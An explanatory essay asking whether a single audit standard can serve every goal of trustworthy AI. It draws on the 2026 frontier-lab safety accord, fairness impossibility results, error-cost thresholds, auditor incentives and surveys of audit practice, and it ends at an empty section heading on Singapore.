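# Can one audit standard cover every goal and use of trustworthy AI?

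## What an audit standard contains and what a single one would mean

An AI audit is an examination of an AI system, or of the organisation behind it, against stated criteria, ending in a reported conclusion. Auditors examine hiring software for bias, forensic software for accuracy and the largest AI developers for the safety of their models. An audit standard is a document that fixes how auditors work, what they check, or both, and the question is whether one standard could cover all of these audits. It became a practical question in the United States on 29 September 2026, when six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed a voluntary accord with the White House. The accord says that an independent external auditor or evaluator should assess whether each company's safety controls work, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety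 Accord* (2026). Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026) reports that the companies have since promised to hire auditors by 31 December 2026, a month before their deadline of 31 January 2027 for having minimum internal standards for the controls. Nobody has set a date for finishing the audits. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord leaves open who may act as an auditor and what independence means, so two companies could keep the same promise with audits of very different rigour. The accord does leave both points open, though Desai heads a firm that sells such audits and has an interest in raising them.

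### Audits, tests and certificates

People use the word "audit" loosely. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) reviews 58 documents about AI audits that look beyond the model to the system around it, and concludes that most of what it found resembles evaluation more than formal audit. It uses three criteria from aerospace: the auditors are independent outsiders, they follow a traceable process under a standard or certification framework, and they test at the level of the claim, so that a claim about a whole system needs a test of the whole system. These criteria are stricter than the definition above, which allows audits by a company's own staff. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) also has a looser general definition, which requires only a "qualified party" who works systematically from evidence, with independence reserved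 for the particular kind of audit the paper recommends.

One way to test a program that ranks job applicants is to give it applications that experts have already ranked and count the disagreements. A benchmark is a test with fixed questions that can be given to many models. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) defines *benchmark evaluation* as comparing a model's outputs with a fixed test set, usually by machine and without human subjects. Brundage and colleagues call any activity that measures or characterises a system an evaluation, and any activity that confirms a particular claim, such as a figure for the computing power used in training, a verification. An auditor may do both, and adds a set of criteria and a conclusion that other people can rely on. A benchmark score of 88 per cent does not become such a conclusion until somebody has decided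 what score the job needs and whether the benchmark resembles the job.

A risk assessment is more open-ended. Assessors ask what could go wrong, for whom, and how badly. In several of the audits that Davis and colleagues reviewed, the risk assessment came first and helped the auditors decide which parts of the system to examine. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *AI assurance?* (2023) instead treats an audit as a possible part of a risk or impact assessment. The order matters little as long as nobody presents a list of possible harms as a finding that the system meets its criteria.

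Many audits end without a certificate. Gaia-X's *Attestation* reproduces the entry from ISO/IEC 17000:2020, the international vocabulary for this field, which defines an attestation as a statement, based on a decision, that someone has demonstrated that specified requirements are fulfilled. Certification is an attestation made by an outside party. According to the same entry, the statement gives no legal guarantee by itself, which buyers of certified products may overlook. An auditor of the ranking program could write up four weaknesses, certify nothing, and still have done the job properly.

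### Who audits, and what they audit

An organisation's own staff carry out internal audits, while outsiders carry out external ones. Internal auditors can see the code and training data early and have faults fixed before release. However, Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, note that outsiders, including the public, do not regard internal audits as independent, and that companies rarely publish the results. External auditors are easier to believe, but they depend on the company for access, and if they start after launch, the harms they find may already have affected people. Some audits fall between the two. Davis and colleagues describe a "collaborative" audit of the hiring platform Pymetrics, in which outsiders worked with the company to get information. They covered only one product because they could not get the access they needed for the company's other tools.

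Audits also differ in what they examine. In a product audit, the auditor examines the finished system and its outputs. The news organisation ProPublica did this with COMPAS, a program that American courts use to predict reoffending, and found racial bias. In a process audit, the auditor examines how developers gathered the data and trained and tested the system. *The necessity of AI audit standards boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2025) makes a good case for process audits because an attacker can tamper with training data in ways that leave no perceptible trace in the finished model. The paper compares AI with medicines and nuclear power, where inspectors cannot judge safety from the end product alone.

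An organisation audit examines the company, including who decides on a release, how well staff guard the models, and what happens when junior staff raise a warning. Brundage and colleagues favour this for developers of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time), partly because a model can do harm inside the company without reaching a customer. They call drawing a conclusion about the whole from a test of one part an "abstraction error". Davis and colleagues found an instance in a study that was presented as an audit of *systems* for recognising skin cancer but measured only the *models*, by figures such as sensitivity (the share of true cases that a model catches).

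### The parts of an audit standard

A complete audit standard has six parts: auditor requirements, rules on access and evidence, criteria, measures, pass marks and rules on reporting. Many real standards lack one or more of them.

Auditor requirements specify who may do the work, based on competence and independence. Desai gives the example of a firm that helps a developer design its safety controls and then audits those controls. To prevent such conflicts of interest, Brundage and colleagues propose compulsory disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods for people who move between auditing and the industry, and standard contract terms that stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor.

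Rules on access and evidence set what auditors may see and how much they must see before drawing conclusions. Access can range from only putting questions to a model and reading its answers, known as black-box access, to inspecting its internal workings, reading training and governance records, and interviewing staff. How much auditors examine limits the assurance level, meaning how much confidence they can claim in their conclusions. An auditor who relied on the company's own description of its training process should say so, and should claim less confidence than one who checked it.

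Much confusion about "one standard" comes from mixing up criteria, measures and pass marks. For the ranking program, a criterion might be that it does not favour men over women. A measure for that criterion is the share of women it puts forward divided by the share of men it puts forward. A pass mark is the lowest acceptable value of that measure, say 0.9. An auditor could keep the same criterion but use a different measure, such as how often the program wrongly rejects well-qualified women compared with well-qualified men, or keep the same measure but set a different pass mark.

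A pass mark is also optional. Of the documents that Davis and colleagues reviewed, 53.4 per cent had numerical results as an output and only 34.5 per cent had a pass, a fail or some other fixed category (one audit could have several kinds of output).

Reporting rules determine what readers learn from an audit. Brundage and colleagues want every report to give the scope, the assurance level, the conclusions and the reasoning behind them, the conditions under which the conclusions hold, and recommendations. Scope deserves more attention than it usually gets. Desai warns that when an auditor has agreed to leave out the main risks, customers may mistake a favourable report on the rest for an endorsement of the whole system.

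### Standards for AI systems and standards for audits

Manheim and colleagues distinguish AI standards, which define what systems must do or what vendors must do with them, from AI *audit* standards, which define how auditors should conduct audits. Of these six parts, criteria and pass marks belong to standards for systems, while rules on auditors, access, evidence and reports belong to standards for audits. Measures belong partly to each, since choosing a ratio of selection rates, for example, means deciding both how to check for fairness and what fairness is.

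Financial audit has long separated the rules for preparing accounts from the rules for examining them. The International Accounting Standards Board writes the rules companies follow in preparing their accounts, and the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board writes the rules auditors follow in examining them. The same auditing rules apply to a bank and a bakery. One consequence, which Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2024) observe in the preprint of *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards*, is that a firm whose debts exceed its assets may be insolvent but has not failed its audit, provided its accounts show the insolvency truthfully. If a firm lies to its auditor, however, they think the auditor should report the lie even after the firm has corrected it.

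They apply the same reasoning to copyright. An auditor can establish whether a developer trained a model on copyrighted books, and lawmakers can decide whether that is allowed. (Even so, the preprint has the accounting boards, FASB and IASB, in a list of bodies that produce *auditing* standards, which shows how easily the two kinds run together.)

The comparison with financial auditing is limited because financial auditors check accounts against settled accounting rules, while AI auditors often have no equivalent rules. Brundage and colleagues accept that auditing needs a meaningful set of safety and security standards. Even good rules for auditors do not provide those standards.

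### Three meanings of "single"

A single audit standard could mean a common method, common criteria or a common pass mark. A common method is a shared set of rules on auditor independence and competence, evidence, access and reporting that applies whatever the auditor is checking. Common criteria are a shared list of requirements. A common pass mark is a shared threshold between acceptable and unacceptable results.

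If the ranking program and a program that looks for tumours in scans were audited by a common method, both auditors would meet the same test of independence and write reports in the same form, though one might check for sex bias and the other for missed cancers. With common criteria, both would work through the same list, including fairness and reliability. With a common pass mark, both programs would have to reach the same figure, for example by missing no more than five in every hundred of the cases they should catch. An employer might accept that figure, but a hospital might well not, and it would be odd to require them to agree.

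A common pass mark requires a common criterion and a common measure. In practice it also requires common rules of evidence, because 95 per cent on easy scans and 95 per cent on hard ones are different results. So whoever accepts a common pass mark for some goal has accepted most of the rest for that goal. The reverse does not hold. One can want a common method and leave the criteria to each field, as in ISAE 3000, a general standard for assurance work outside financial audit. One can also want common criteria and let each sector set its own thresholds. One can even want common criteria without a common method, for example because security auditors need clearances and a depth of access that would be pointless for a fairness auditor. Rejecting universal thresholds is therefore compatible with accepting universal rules on independence, and shared auditing rules can succeed even if no single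 list of requirements suits every use.

People do hold these mixed positions. Desai asks for minimum qualifications, disclosed conflicts of interest, open methods and independent quality review, but wants expectations to match the risks involved. This supports standardizing only the method. Brundage and colleagues say they are not offering a "one-size-fits-all approach" to audits, but they propose one scale of assurance levels for frontier AI. Manheim and colleagues want a standing board to revise auditing rules as the technology changes. They distrust fixed numerical limits because, if regulators set a maximum for measured bias and compliance costs money, developers have a reason to reduce bias only to just below that maximum.

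### The goals that auditors check

Any set of common criteria would start from a list of goals. The European Commission's expert group published an influential one for trustworthy AI in 2019. Verma and colleagues set out its seven requirements: people's ability to make their own choices and oversee the system; robustness and safety; privacy and the sound handling of data; transparency; fairness, including diversity and non-discrimination; the well-being of society and the environment; and accountability. Six goals come up most often in the audits discussed in later sections.

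| Goal | Meaning | Evidence an auditor would need |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | The system does not treat people worse because of the group they belong to | Outcomes and error rates for each group, with data on who belongs to which; the make-up of the training data |
| Safety | The system does not cause serious harm in normal use or foreseeable misuse | An analysis of hazards, trials in the setting of use, incident records, tests for dangerous abilities |
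| Reliability or robustness | The system keeps working as specified, including on unfamiliar or damaged inputs | Repeated tests on data from the real setting, stress tests, logs of failures |
| Security | Attackers cannot easily steal, corrupt or take over the system | Simulated attacks, records of who has access, inspection of defences |
| Privacy | The operator uses personal data only as the law and the people concerned allow, and the system does not leak it | Records of where data came from and went, retention rules, attempts to extract personal data from the model |
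| Transparency | People can find out what the system does, how its makers built it and when they are dealing with it | Technical documentation, notices to users, checks on whether readers understand them |

The expert group put robustness and safety under one heading. An audit should assess them separately, because a chatbot that always gives accurate instructions for making a poison is reliable but unsafe.

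Other lists divide the qualities of trustworthy AI differently. Davis and colleagues counted 33 separate qualities in their 58 documents. Transparency appeared in 56.9 per cent of them and robustness in 48.3 per cent. "Lack of bias" (44.8 per cent), "fairness" (31.0 per cent) and "non-discrimination" (25.9 per cent) had separate entries. One document used "trust" as a heading for fairness, autonomy, transparency, reliability, safety and security. Anyone drafting common criteria has to decide first whether such related qualities are one requirement or several.

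Audits also rely on very different kinds of evidence. A fairness auditor can often work with a table of outcomes, provided that it records the groups. Mathematical proof is sometimes possible. The UK government's *Portfolio of AI assurance techniques* includes formal verification, in which an analyst proves that a system satisfies a requirement, but the requirement must be precise enough to state mathematically. Security auditors rely on red-teaming, in which people or automated agents try to break into a system or make it misbehave, and the result depends a good deal on the attackers' skill and knowledge. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) describes methods for testing compliance with AI security standards as underdeveloped. It recommends attack exercises run by governments, which can draw on intelligence about real adversaries that commercial testers may lack.

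## The arguments for one standard and the conflicts between goals

People who want a single standard usually give four reasons: readers could compare results, firms could avoid duplicate audits, somebody could train and supervise auditors, and clients could not shop for the easiest standard. Opponents argue that some goals conflict, that the tolerable amount of error depends on the sector, task, users and affected people, and that different goals need different evidence.

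### What supporters expect from one standard

Suppose two vendors advertise that an outside auditor found their hiring software fair. If one auditor compared selection rates and the other compared error rates, a buyer cannot tell from the reports which product is fairer. BSA, a trade association of software companies, warned the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) that "different audits may measure against different benchmarks", as quoted in the agency's *Role of Standards* (2024). The accounting firm PwC told NTIA that, without a generally accepted body of standards, the word "audit" does not convey how much work the auditor did, what assurance the findings carry or how qualified the auditor is. A common method would resolve PwC's complaint, but resolving BSA's would also require common measures, which is a much larger request.

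Business groups also worry about cost. The International Chamber of Commerce (ICC), which represents more than 45 million companies, argues in *AI governance and standards* (2025) that divergent national and regional requirements raise compliance costs, especially for small firms, and slow work across borders. It partly blames standards bodies for starting new projects when a small revision of an existing standard would do. It wants regional and sectoral standards to be "fully compatible with and wherever possible identical to existing international standards". Yet it also supports "a diverse standardisation ecosystem", so it objects to conflict and duplication between standards more than to their number. Most of the standards it recommends concern how companies manage AI, so adopting them everywhere might spare a firm a second audit of its processes, but not necessarily a second test of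 its product.

Duplication is already likely in Europe. Bologa, writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), expects companies to adopt both ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages AI, and a European standard of July 2026 for providers of high-risk systems. She thinks large companies can absorb the cost but small vendors may struggle. Neither she nor the ICC estimates the cost. Manheim and colleagues note that inconsistent national standards for medicines also duplicate work, and do the most harm in low- and middle-income countries.

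The argument about training starts from a shortage of qualified auditors. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) reports that auditors now learn largely on the job. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) estimates that the British industry employs 12,500 people, but finds it unclear what combination of skills they need. When it was published, none of the existing certificates of competence came from an organisation accredited by the national accreditation service. The British Standards Institution, which sells audits of AI management systems, presents ISO/IEC 42006 as a response to the shortage. That standard sets competence rules for the auditors of such systems. Supervision also needs a standard, because a regulator can hardly discipline an auditor for bad work if the auditor broke no rule. *AI Auditing* (Farley and Lansang, 2025)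 therefore calls on governments to require audits by professionals who follow established standards under government oversight.

The most ambitious proposal comes from scientists. The International Panel on the Information Environment (IPIE), a research body based in Switzerland, asked 16 experts what makes an audit trustworthy, and they called for a comprehensive worldwide framework in *Towards A Global AI Auditing Framework* (2025). The announcement *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists its main features as independent and qualified auditors, full access to models and data, attention to effects around the world, and public findings. All of these fit a common method except attention to effects around the world, which involves allowing for diverse cultural, social and environmental contexts and so is in tension with any fixed list of thresholds.

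NTIA warns that competing standards could create opportunities for arbitrage, or shopping among standards. Faveri, Auld and Renckens (2024), in *AI Audit Objects, Credentialing, and the Race-to-the-Bottom*, expect a similar problem among the organisations that train and certify auditors, which may cut quality to offer cheaper and faster certificates. They want governments to set a minimum level of quality. Reputation gives auditors some incentive to stay honest, because covering up for one client puts their business with all the others at risk. Langenbucher (2026), in *AI Gatekeepers*, gives reasons why this incentive fails in finance: one client's fees may be worth more to the auditor than its wider reputation, outsiders often cannot observe a bad audit even afterwards, and an auditor may want to sell the same client consulting.

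Evidence from another industry suggests that a fixed standard does not solve this problem. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants had to meet pollution limits, and they chose and paid the auditors who measured their emissions. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found that auditors systematically reported emissions just below the limit when true emissions were typically higher. In a two-year experiment, the researchers kept the same limits but changed the market for some plants so that auditors had reason to report accurately. The auditors became more truthful, far fewer plants received a false pass, and the plants cut their pollution. AI auditors may be harder to check, because a second inspector can measure a chimney's emissions again, but two AI auditors may disagree about what fairness means.

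To address the incentive directly, *Outsider Oversight* (2022) proposes that a regulator or accreditation body choose the auditor, or that a central fund pay. It also proposes an oversight board, modeled on the one for auditors of American public companies, that would set the scope and standards of audits and discipline auditors who break them. One body could do all this while using several standards, so the argument from shopping supports common supervision more strongly than common criteria.

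### Three fairness tests and one program

The claim that goals conflict has its clearest proof within a single goal, fairness. Take a program that labels defendants high-risk or low-risk according to whether it expects them to reoffend. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, shows that four figures for any group obey this equation:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

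- p is the base rate, the share of the group who reoffend.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of those labelled high-risk who reoffend.
- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders whom the program labels low-risk.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of non-reoffenders whom the program labels high-risk.

The equation follows from counting correct and false high-risk labels. In a group of N people, the program correctly labels N × p × (1 − FNR) reoffenders as high-risk. For every correct high-risk label, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false ones. Dividing the number of false labels by the N × (1 − p) people who do not reoffend gives the false positive rate.

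For example, two groups of 1,000 people could have base rates of 0.5 and 0.2, while the program has a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.2 in both.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffenders (base rate) | 500 (0.5) | 200 (0.2) |
| Reoffenders labelled high-risk | 400 | 160 |
| Reoffenders labelled low-risk (FNR) | 100 (0.2) | 40 (0.2) |
| Non-reoffenders labelled high-risk (FPR) | 100 (0.20) | 40 (0.05) |
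| Everyone labelled high-risk (selection rate) | 500 (0.5) | 200 (0.2) |
| Share of high-risk labels that are correct (PPV) | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The program passes the test of *predictive parity*, because a high-risk label is equally reliable in both groups. It fails *error rate balance*, which requires equal false positive and false negative rates: a person in group A who does not reoffend is four times as likely to get the high-risk label as such a person in group B. It also fails *statistical parity*, which requires equal selection rates. (If a hiring program selected applicants at these rates, its impact ratio, the lower selection rate divided by the higher, would be 0.4, half the four-fifths that American employment guidelines use as a rule of thumb.)

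The developer cannot fix one failure without causing another. To raise group B's false positive rate to 0.20 without missing more reoffenders, the program would have to label 160 non-reoffenders high-risk alongside the 160 reoffenders it labels correctly, so the label would be right only half the time in that group. To reach statistical parity by labelling half of group B high-risk, it would have to mislabel at least 300 people, because only 200 reoffend.

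Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a similar result for programs that give probabilities instead of labels. They set three conditions. Within each group, scores must match the actual rate of reoffending, so that 30 per cent of the people with a score of 0.3 reoffend. The average score of people who reoffend must be the same in both groups, and so must the average score of people who do not. A program can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or if the groups have equal base rates, and it can approximately meet them only if one of those exceptions nearly holds. The theorem applies to any method of computing scores, and to human judges too. For yes-or-no labels, Chouldechova's equation allows one further exception: a program that never raises a false alarm has a PPV of 1 and an FPR of 0 in both groups,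 and can also miss the same share of reoffenders in each.

The result explains most of the dispute over COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending. ProPublica found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as their white counterparts to get a high-risk label. The developer, Northpointe, replied, also correctly, that its scores satisfied predictive parity. In the Florida data that Chouldechova analysed, 51 per cent of black defendants and 39 per cent of white defendants reoffended. With those base rates, even a program with equal PPVs and equal false negative rates would have a false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for black defendants. The base rates deserve some suspicion, however, because such data typically record arrests. If police arrest one group more readily for the same conduct, part of the difference in base rates comes from policing.

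A standard can still pick one fairness test, but it cannot require all of them where base rates differ between groups. No single test suits every use. Chouldechova finds statistical parity hard to justify for predicting reoffending but well suited to employment and university admissions, where the law may require it. Fairness can therefore be a common criterion, but how it is measured has to depend on the use.

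Conflicts between different goals are common, but the evidence for them is weaker. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) reviews 74 studies and lists possible losses of accuracy, fairness, privacy and explainability when developers make a system more robust. No theorem shows that these losses are unavoidable in general, and better engineering may reduce them.

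### How much error is tolerable

Faveri and colleagues ask whether a system should pass at 50 per cent, 80 per cent or 81 per cent. The answer depends on what the errors cost, and a simple rule shows how. A program estimates the probability q that a person has some condition, and its user must decide whether to act. Let cFP be the cost of a false alarm and cFN the cost of a missed case. Acting costs (1 − q) × cFP on average and doing nothing costs q × cFN, so acting is cheaper when

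q > cFP/(cFP + cFN)

If a missed case and a false alarm are equally harmful, the user should act when the predicted probability is above 0.5. If a missed case is nine times as harmful as a false alarm, the threshold falls to 1/(1 + 9), or 0.1. A hospital might accept that ratio when the condition is a treatable cancer and the next step is a harmless scan.

To see how this affects a common pass mark, suppose two users apply the same program to 1,000 people, 250 of whom have the condition. The program gives 500 people a probability of 0.04, 300 a probability of 0.3 and 200 a probability of 0.7. The probabilities are accurate, so these groups contain 20, 90 and 140 cases.

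| | Act above 0.5 | Act above 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| People flagged | 200 | 500 |
| False alarms (share of the 750 without the condition) | 60 (8%) | 270 (36%) |
| Missed cases (share of the 250 with it) | 110 (44%) | 20 (8%) |
| Total cost if each error costs 1 | 170 | 290 |
| Total cost if a false alarm costs 1 and a missed case 9 | 1,050 | 450 |

The two users are right to choose different columns. A pass mark that allowed at most 10 per cent missed cases would raise the first user's costs from 170 to 290. A pass mark that allowed at most 10 per cent false alarms would raise the second user's costs from 450 to 1,050. If the standard imposed both limits, the program would fail at either threshold. If the standard loosened both limits until the program passed at each user's threshold, it would also pass a program that missed 44 per cent of cases and raised false alarms for 36 per cent of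 everyone else. With equal costs, such a program does worse than flagging nobody (380 against 250), and with the nine-to-one ratio it does worse than flagging everybody (1,260 against 750).

Even within one use, people can dispute how bad each kind of error is. Chouldechova cites estimates that missing a future reoffender is between 2.6 and more than 15 times as bad as a false alarm. Under the rule, the threshold falls from 0.28 to about 0.06 across that range. Defendants and potential victims will not agree on a ratio, and an auditor has no special authority to choose one for them.

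### Evidence and confidentiality

Even a single goal may need several kinds of evidence. An image classifier that stays accurate under a certain amount of random noise may still fail in fog, so Owotogbe and colleagues conclude that robustness auditors cannot rely on one fixed procedure. The level of assurance needed also depends on the audit's purpose. Brundage and colleagues contrast audits that help a private party make a decision with audits that make a commitment credible where trust is limited. They argue that requiring the same assurance from both would either weaken the audits that most need to be strong or overburden the rest.

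This is a good argument against a common test procedure but a weak one against common rules of evidence. Financial auditing already has such rules, and *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* adapts the financial auditing model to AI as a "criterion audit". Owotogbe and colleagues themselves find that all robustness audits need, among other things, a defined object, relevant evidence and a documented basis for the conclusion.

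Rules on disclosure are harder to share, because openness conflicts with security, privacy and trade secrets. Verma and colleagues say this conflict creates ambiguity for developers and auditors, and that some companies may deliberately invoke trade secrets to keep outsiders away. Companies also have honest reasons for caution. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that opening up models and datasets can create security and privacy risks, and that European regulators may handle personal data only as far as is necessary and proportionate. The risk also depends on what is being audited, since a fairness auditor can usually publish selection rates without harm, while a security auditor who published every successful attack would help future attackers.

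Publishing a test can also spoil it. If the questions reach a model's training data, a good score no longer shows much. Manheim and colleagues warn that selection effects can invalidate a benchmark if a developer has the questions, even if it does not train on them. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) makes a related point using Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. It concludes that some outside overseers should remain free of rigid standards and entrenched audit processes.

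A standard can resolve part of the conflict by separating what auditors may see from what they must publish. Financial auditors get extensive access and keep most of what they find confidential. Langenbucher proposes two layers of disclosure for AI. Auditors would publish their testing methods and standards in aggregate, and each audited system would get only a compact certificate or score. This protects secrets reasonably well, but a compact score omits choices that the reader needs to know to interpret it, such as the fairness test and the threshold.

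### Requiring reasons instead of thresholds

Supporters have a good reply to all these objections. A common standard can require auditors to state and justify each choice without prescribing it. For the reoffending program, it could require them to report the base rate, PPV, both error rates and the selection rate for every group, along with the chosen fairness test, the weight given to each kind of error and the name of whoever chose them. A reader who would weigh the errors differently could then work out a different threshold. The auditors interviewed for *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (2024) wanted frameworks that were both more standardised and more specific to context, and this approach would go some way towards that.

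Owotogbe and colleagues show what such a standard might look like for robustness. Under their 44 requirements, auditors must define the claim, the system's boundary, the disturbances and any exclusions, and document how robustness may conflict with accuracy, fairness, privacy, safety or cost. The requirements include no method for resolving these conflicts. When 128 practitioners rated 43 of the requirements, 81 per cent of the ratings expressed agreement. That is encouraging, but only about 8 per cent of the people invited responded, and agreeing with a sensible requirement is easier than carrying it out. Nobody has yet tested the set in real audits.

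Under this reply, the standard would have no common pass mark and, for fairness, no common measure either. According to NTIA, if a standard shows how to measure risk but sets no limit, a company that complies may not have managed its risks acceptably, and governments must set the limits separately. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, told the agency that a standard for bias audits may have to specify how much variation between groups is permissible, which is a value judgement. The developer or its auditor will make that judgement if lawmakers and standards bodies do not.

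Flexible rules can also permit poor audits. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026) found five audits of forensic software that could all count as compliant while falling short of their standard's goals. Certification could make this worse, since the UK government warns that certifying audit processes too early may imply a consensus that does not exist. A client that could no longer choose an easy standard could still shop for an auditor who accepts a weak justification, and only a supervisor willing to reject such justifications could prevent this.

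## How far AI audits and tests vary today

Two audits may differ because their purposes differ, or because nobody made sure that they matched. A difference is justified when the auditor can point to something about the goal, the system or its use that calls for it, and would keep it even after learning that a colleague had done otherwise. It is an inconsistency when it comes from habit, accident or omission. Justified differences are a reason against a common standard, at least for the part of the audit where they occur, but a common standard should remove inconsistencies. Telling the two apart requires knowing why an auditor made a choice, which documents about AI audits often leave out.

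### Audits in the research literature

Davis and colleagues published the latest broad survey in August 2026. In November 2024, they searched six databases for documents that mention AI or algorithms within a few words of auditing. Including 77 from their own collection, they screened 4,259 documents. They kept the 58, all in English, that cover the system around the model, not only the model itself.

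Fewer than 5 per cent of the 58 documents refer to an established standard or certification scheme. Together they describe more than 28 approaches to auditing, including scorecards, simulations and mobile apps. On average, each document covers seven qualities to check. The documents mention more than ten roles, including developers, end-users, managers, outside vendors and experts in the field where the system is used. Over half name no auditor role. Almost two-thirds divide the work among several roles, and it is often unclear who leads the audit or is accountable for the result.

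Some of this variation makes sense because audits have different purposes. Audits of the links between training data and model tend to involve developers, who have the necessary access, while audits of a system in use in a hospital or police force tend to involve outside experts and end-users. One document on radiology software calls for a radiologist and a data scientist to review together every case the AI got wrong, but an audit of hiring software would not need a radiologist. Differences in purpose do not explain, however, why a document would fail to specify who does the audit, since readers of any audit need to know this to judge whether the auditor was independent.

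The figures describe the research literature better than the work of practicing auditors. About two-thirds of the documents propose an audit instead of carrying one out, and researchers who propose an audit usually have to offer something new, which probably inflates the number of approaches. The review also leaves out the standards of ISO and IEEE, the two big international standards bodies in this field, and the databases it searched may miss work by companies and campaign groups. ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI, dates only from 2023, so most of the researchers had little or no chance to cite it. Other researchers' comparisons of finished audit reports, under the EU's Digital Services Act and New York City's hiring law, are closer to practice.

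*AI auditing: The Broken Bus on the Road to AI Accountability* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) compares 341 academic audit studies from 2018 to 2022 with audits by journalists, civil-society groups, governments, companies, consultancies and law firms. Many of the differences it reports are explained by the auditors' motives. Foxglove, a non-profit law firm, interviews people whom a system has harmed and brings legal challenges on their behalf. Its work led the UK Home Office to stop using an algorithm that sorted visa applications. Luminos.Law checks legal compliance for corporate clients and markets much of its work as confidential. One set of rules on access could hardly suit both firms, because Luminos.Law works with the company's consent and Foxglove usually has to work without it. The academic part of the sample comes from computing conferences and leaves out economics, sociology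 and general journals such as *Science*. Birhane, Steed and colleagues also found little public information on how consultancies carry out their tests, so it is not possible to tell whether the differences among those tests are appropriate.

*Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure*, by Ojewale, Steed and colleagues, catalogues 390 audit tools and draws on 27 interviews with 35 practitioners from 24 organisations. Nearly half of the tools were meant to help auditors find, write or manage standards, but 75 of these were statements of principle, and only 8 per cent of the standards tools included any code or data. Auditors therefore had plenty of standards to choose from, but few that specified what to measure. One interviewee, from a civil-society group, saw lawmakers adopting the language of audits and still wondered "What are we auditing for?" The paper also cites an earlier survey of 152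 practitioners, of whom 62 per cent used existing tools but only 7 per cent followed a standardised framework for the whole audit. That gap looks more like inconsistent practice than like audits tailored to different purposes, though the survey figures do not show why so few people used a framework. The researchers found interviewees through their own contacts and those contacts' referrals, and held 22 of the interviews with people based in North America and five with people in Europe. Their search for tools ended in September 2023.

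Later work covers newer kinds of AI system but still finds much the same variety in audits. The sample of Birhane and colleagues stops in 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared, whereas 29.3 per cent of the documents in the newer review concern general-purpose, generative or multi-modal systems. The more useful change is that, besides surveying what auditors do, people have begun to try one procedure on several systems and to give several testers the same system.

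### One framework on two systems

The best evidence for a shared framework comes from Carnegie Mellon University, where Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues wrote a procedure for outside assessors and tried it on two very different systems (*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, 2026). They call it assurance because they want assessors to help improve a system as well as find fault with it, but it has the main parts of an audit, including stated criteria and a graded conclusion.

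The assessor starts by identifying the people in six roles: leaders, designers, developers, deployers, end-users and members of affected communities. A table shows how much responsibility each role has for each stage of the system's life, from deciding whether AI is worth using to monitoring it after release. The assessor interviews these people, collects data, code and documents, and then grades a list of topics from "lagging" to "industry-leading". Each topic gets one grade for the process and one for the outcome. Finally, the assessor gives the whole system one of four ratings, with the lowest meaning that the assessor did not get enough access to judge.

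One system labelled business documents at a large private firm, which had already retired it. The other was a tool for allocating housing assistance at a public agency, which was still testing it. The researchers interviewed four people about the document tool and seven about the housing tool, and found two problems that an accuracy test would have missed. At the firm, leaders had pushed for the project to show that the business was doing something with AI, despite scant evidence that it was feasible. At the agency, an end-user wanted to know what effect the model would later have but had no way to find out.

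The roles, stages and grading scheme could serve both systems, but the questions needed more work. After the interviews at the firm, the researchers found gaps in their questions for certain roles about certain stages, and they revised the questions before going to the agency. Some non-technical staff there still struggled, and one doubted that people in need of housing would understand the questions at all. Words such as "harm" and "data" also mean different things in finance and healthcare. Six outside experts reviewed the framework. Some suggested that companies that buy a model would need an extra role for whoever integrates it and might have to skip or replace some stages. One expert found the framework less applicable to general-purpose AI, and another thought it was too high-level.

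Most of these adaptations fit their purpose. An interviewer has good reason to word a question differently for a developer and a housing worker, and can still grade both answers on the same scale. The grades are general because they leave the specifics open. On whether a system suits the organisation, for example, the top grade requires an outcome that matches existing best practice and fits the business model, and the assessor has to find out what those are. The framework therefore offers a common method and criteria, but most of the measuring is specific to each case.

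The evidence is thin, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge. They collected no data, performance figures or documentation from either system, so they properly tested only the half of the framework that deals with process. They interviewed nobody from the affected communities. The interviews at the firm helped shape the framework, so only the work at the agency tested a version that already existed. Some experts worried that assessors would judge inconsistently, and the researchers could not check this because no second team graded the same systems. Three experts suggested that companies would be more willing to take part if the process were specific to their field, which counts somewhat against a single framework even if it works. PwC, which stands to gain from a market in such assessments, sponsored the centre that helped fund the research.

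### Singapore's pilot and sandbox

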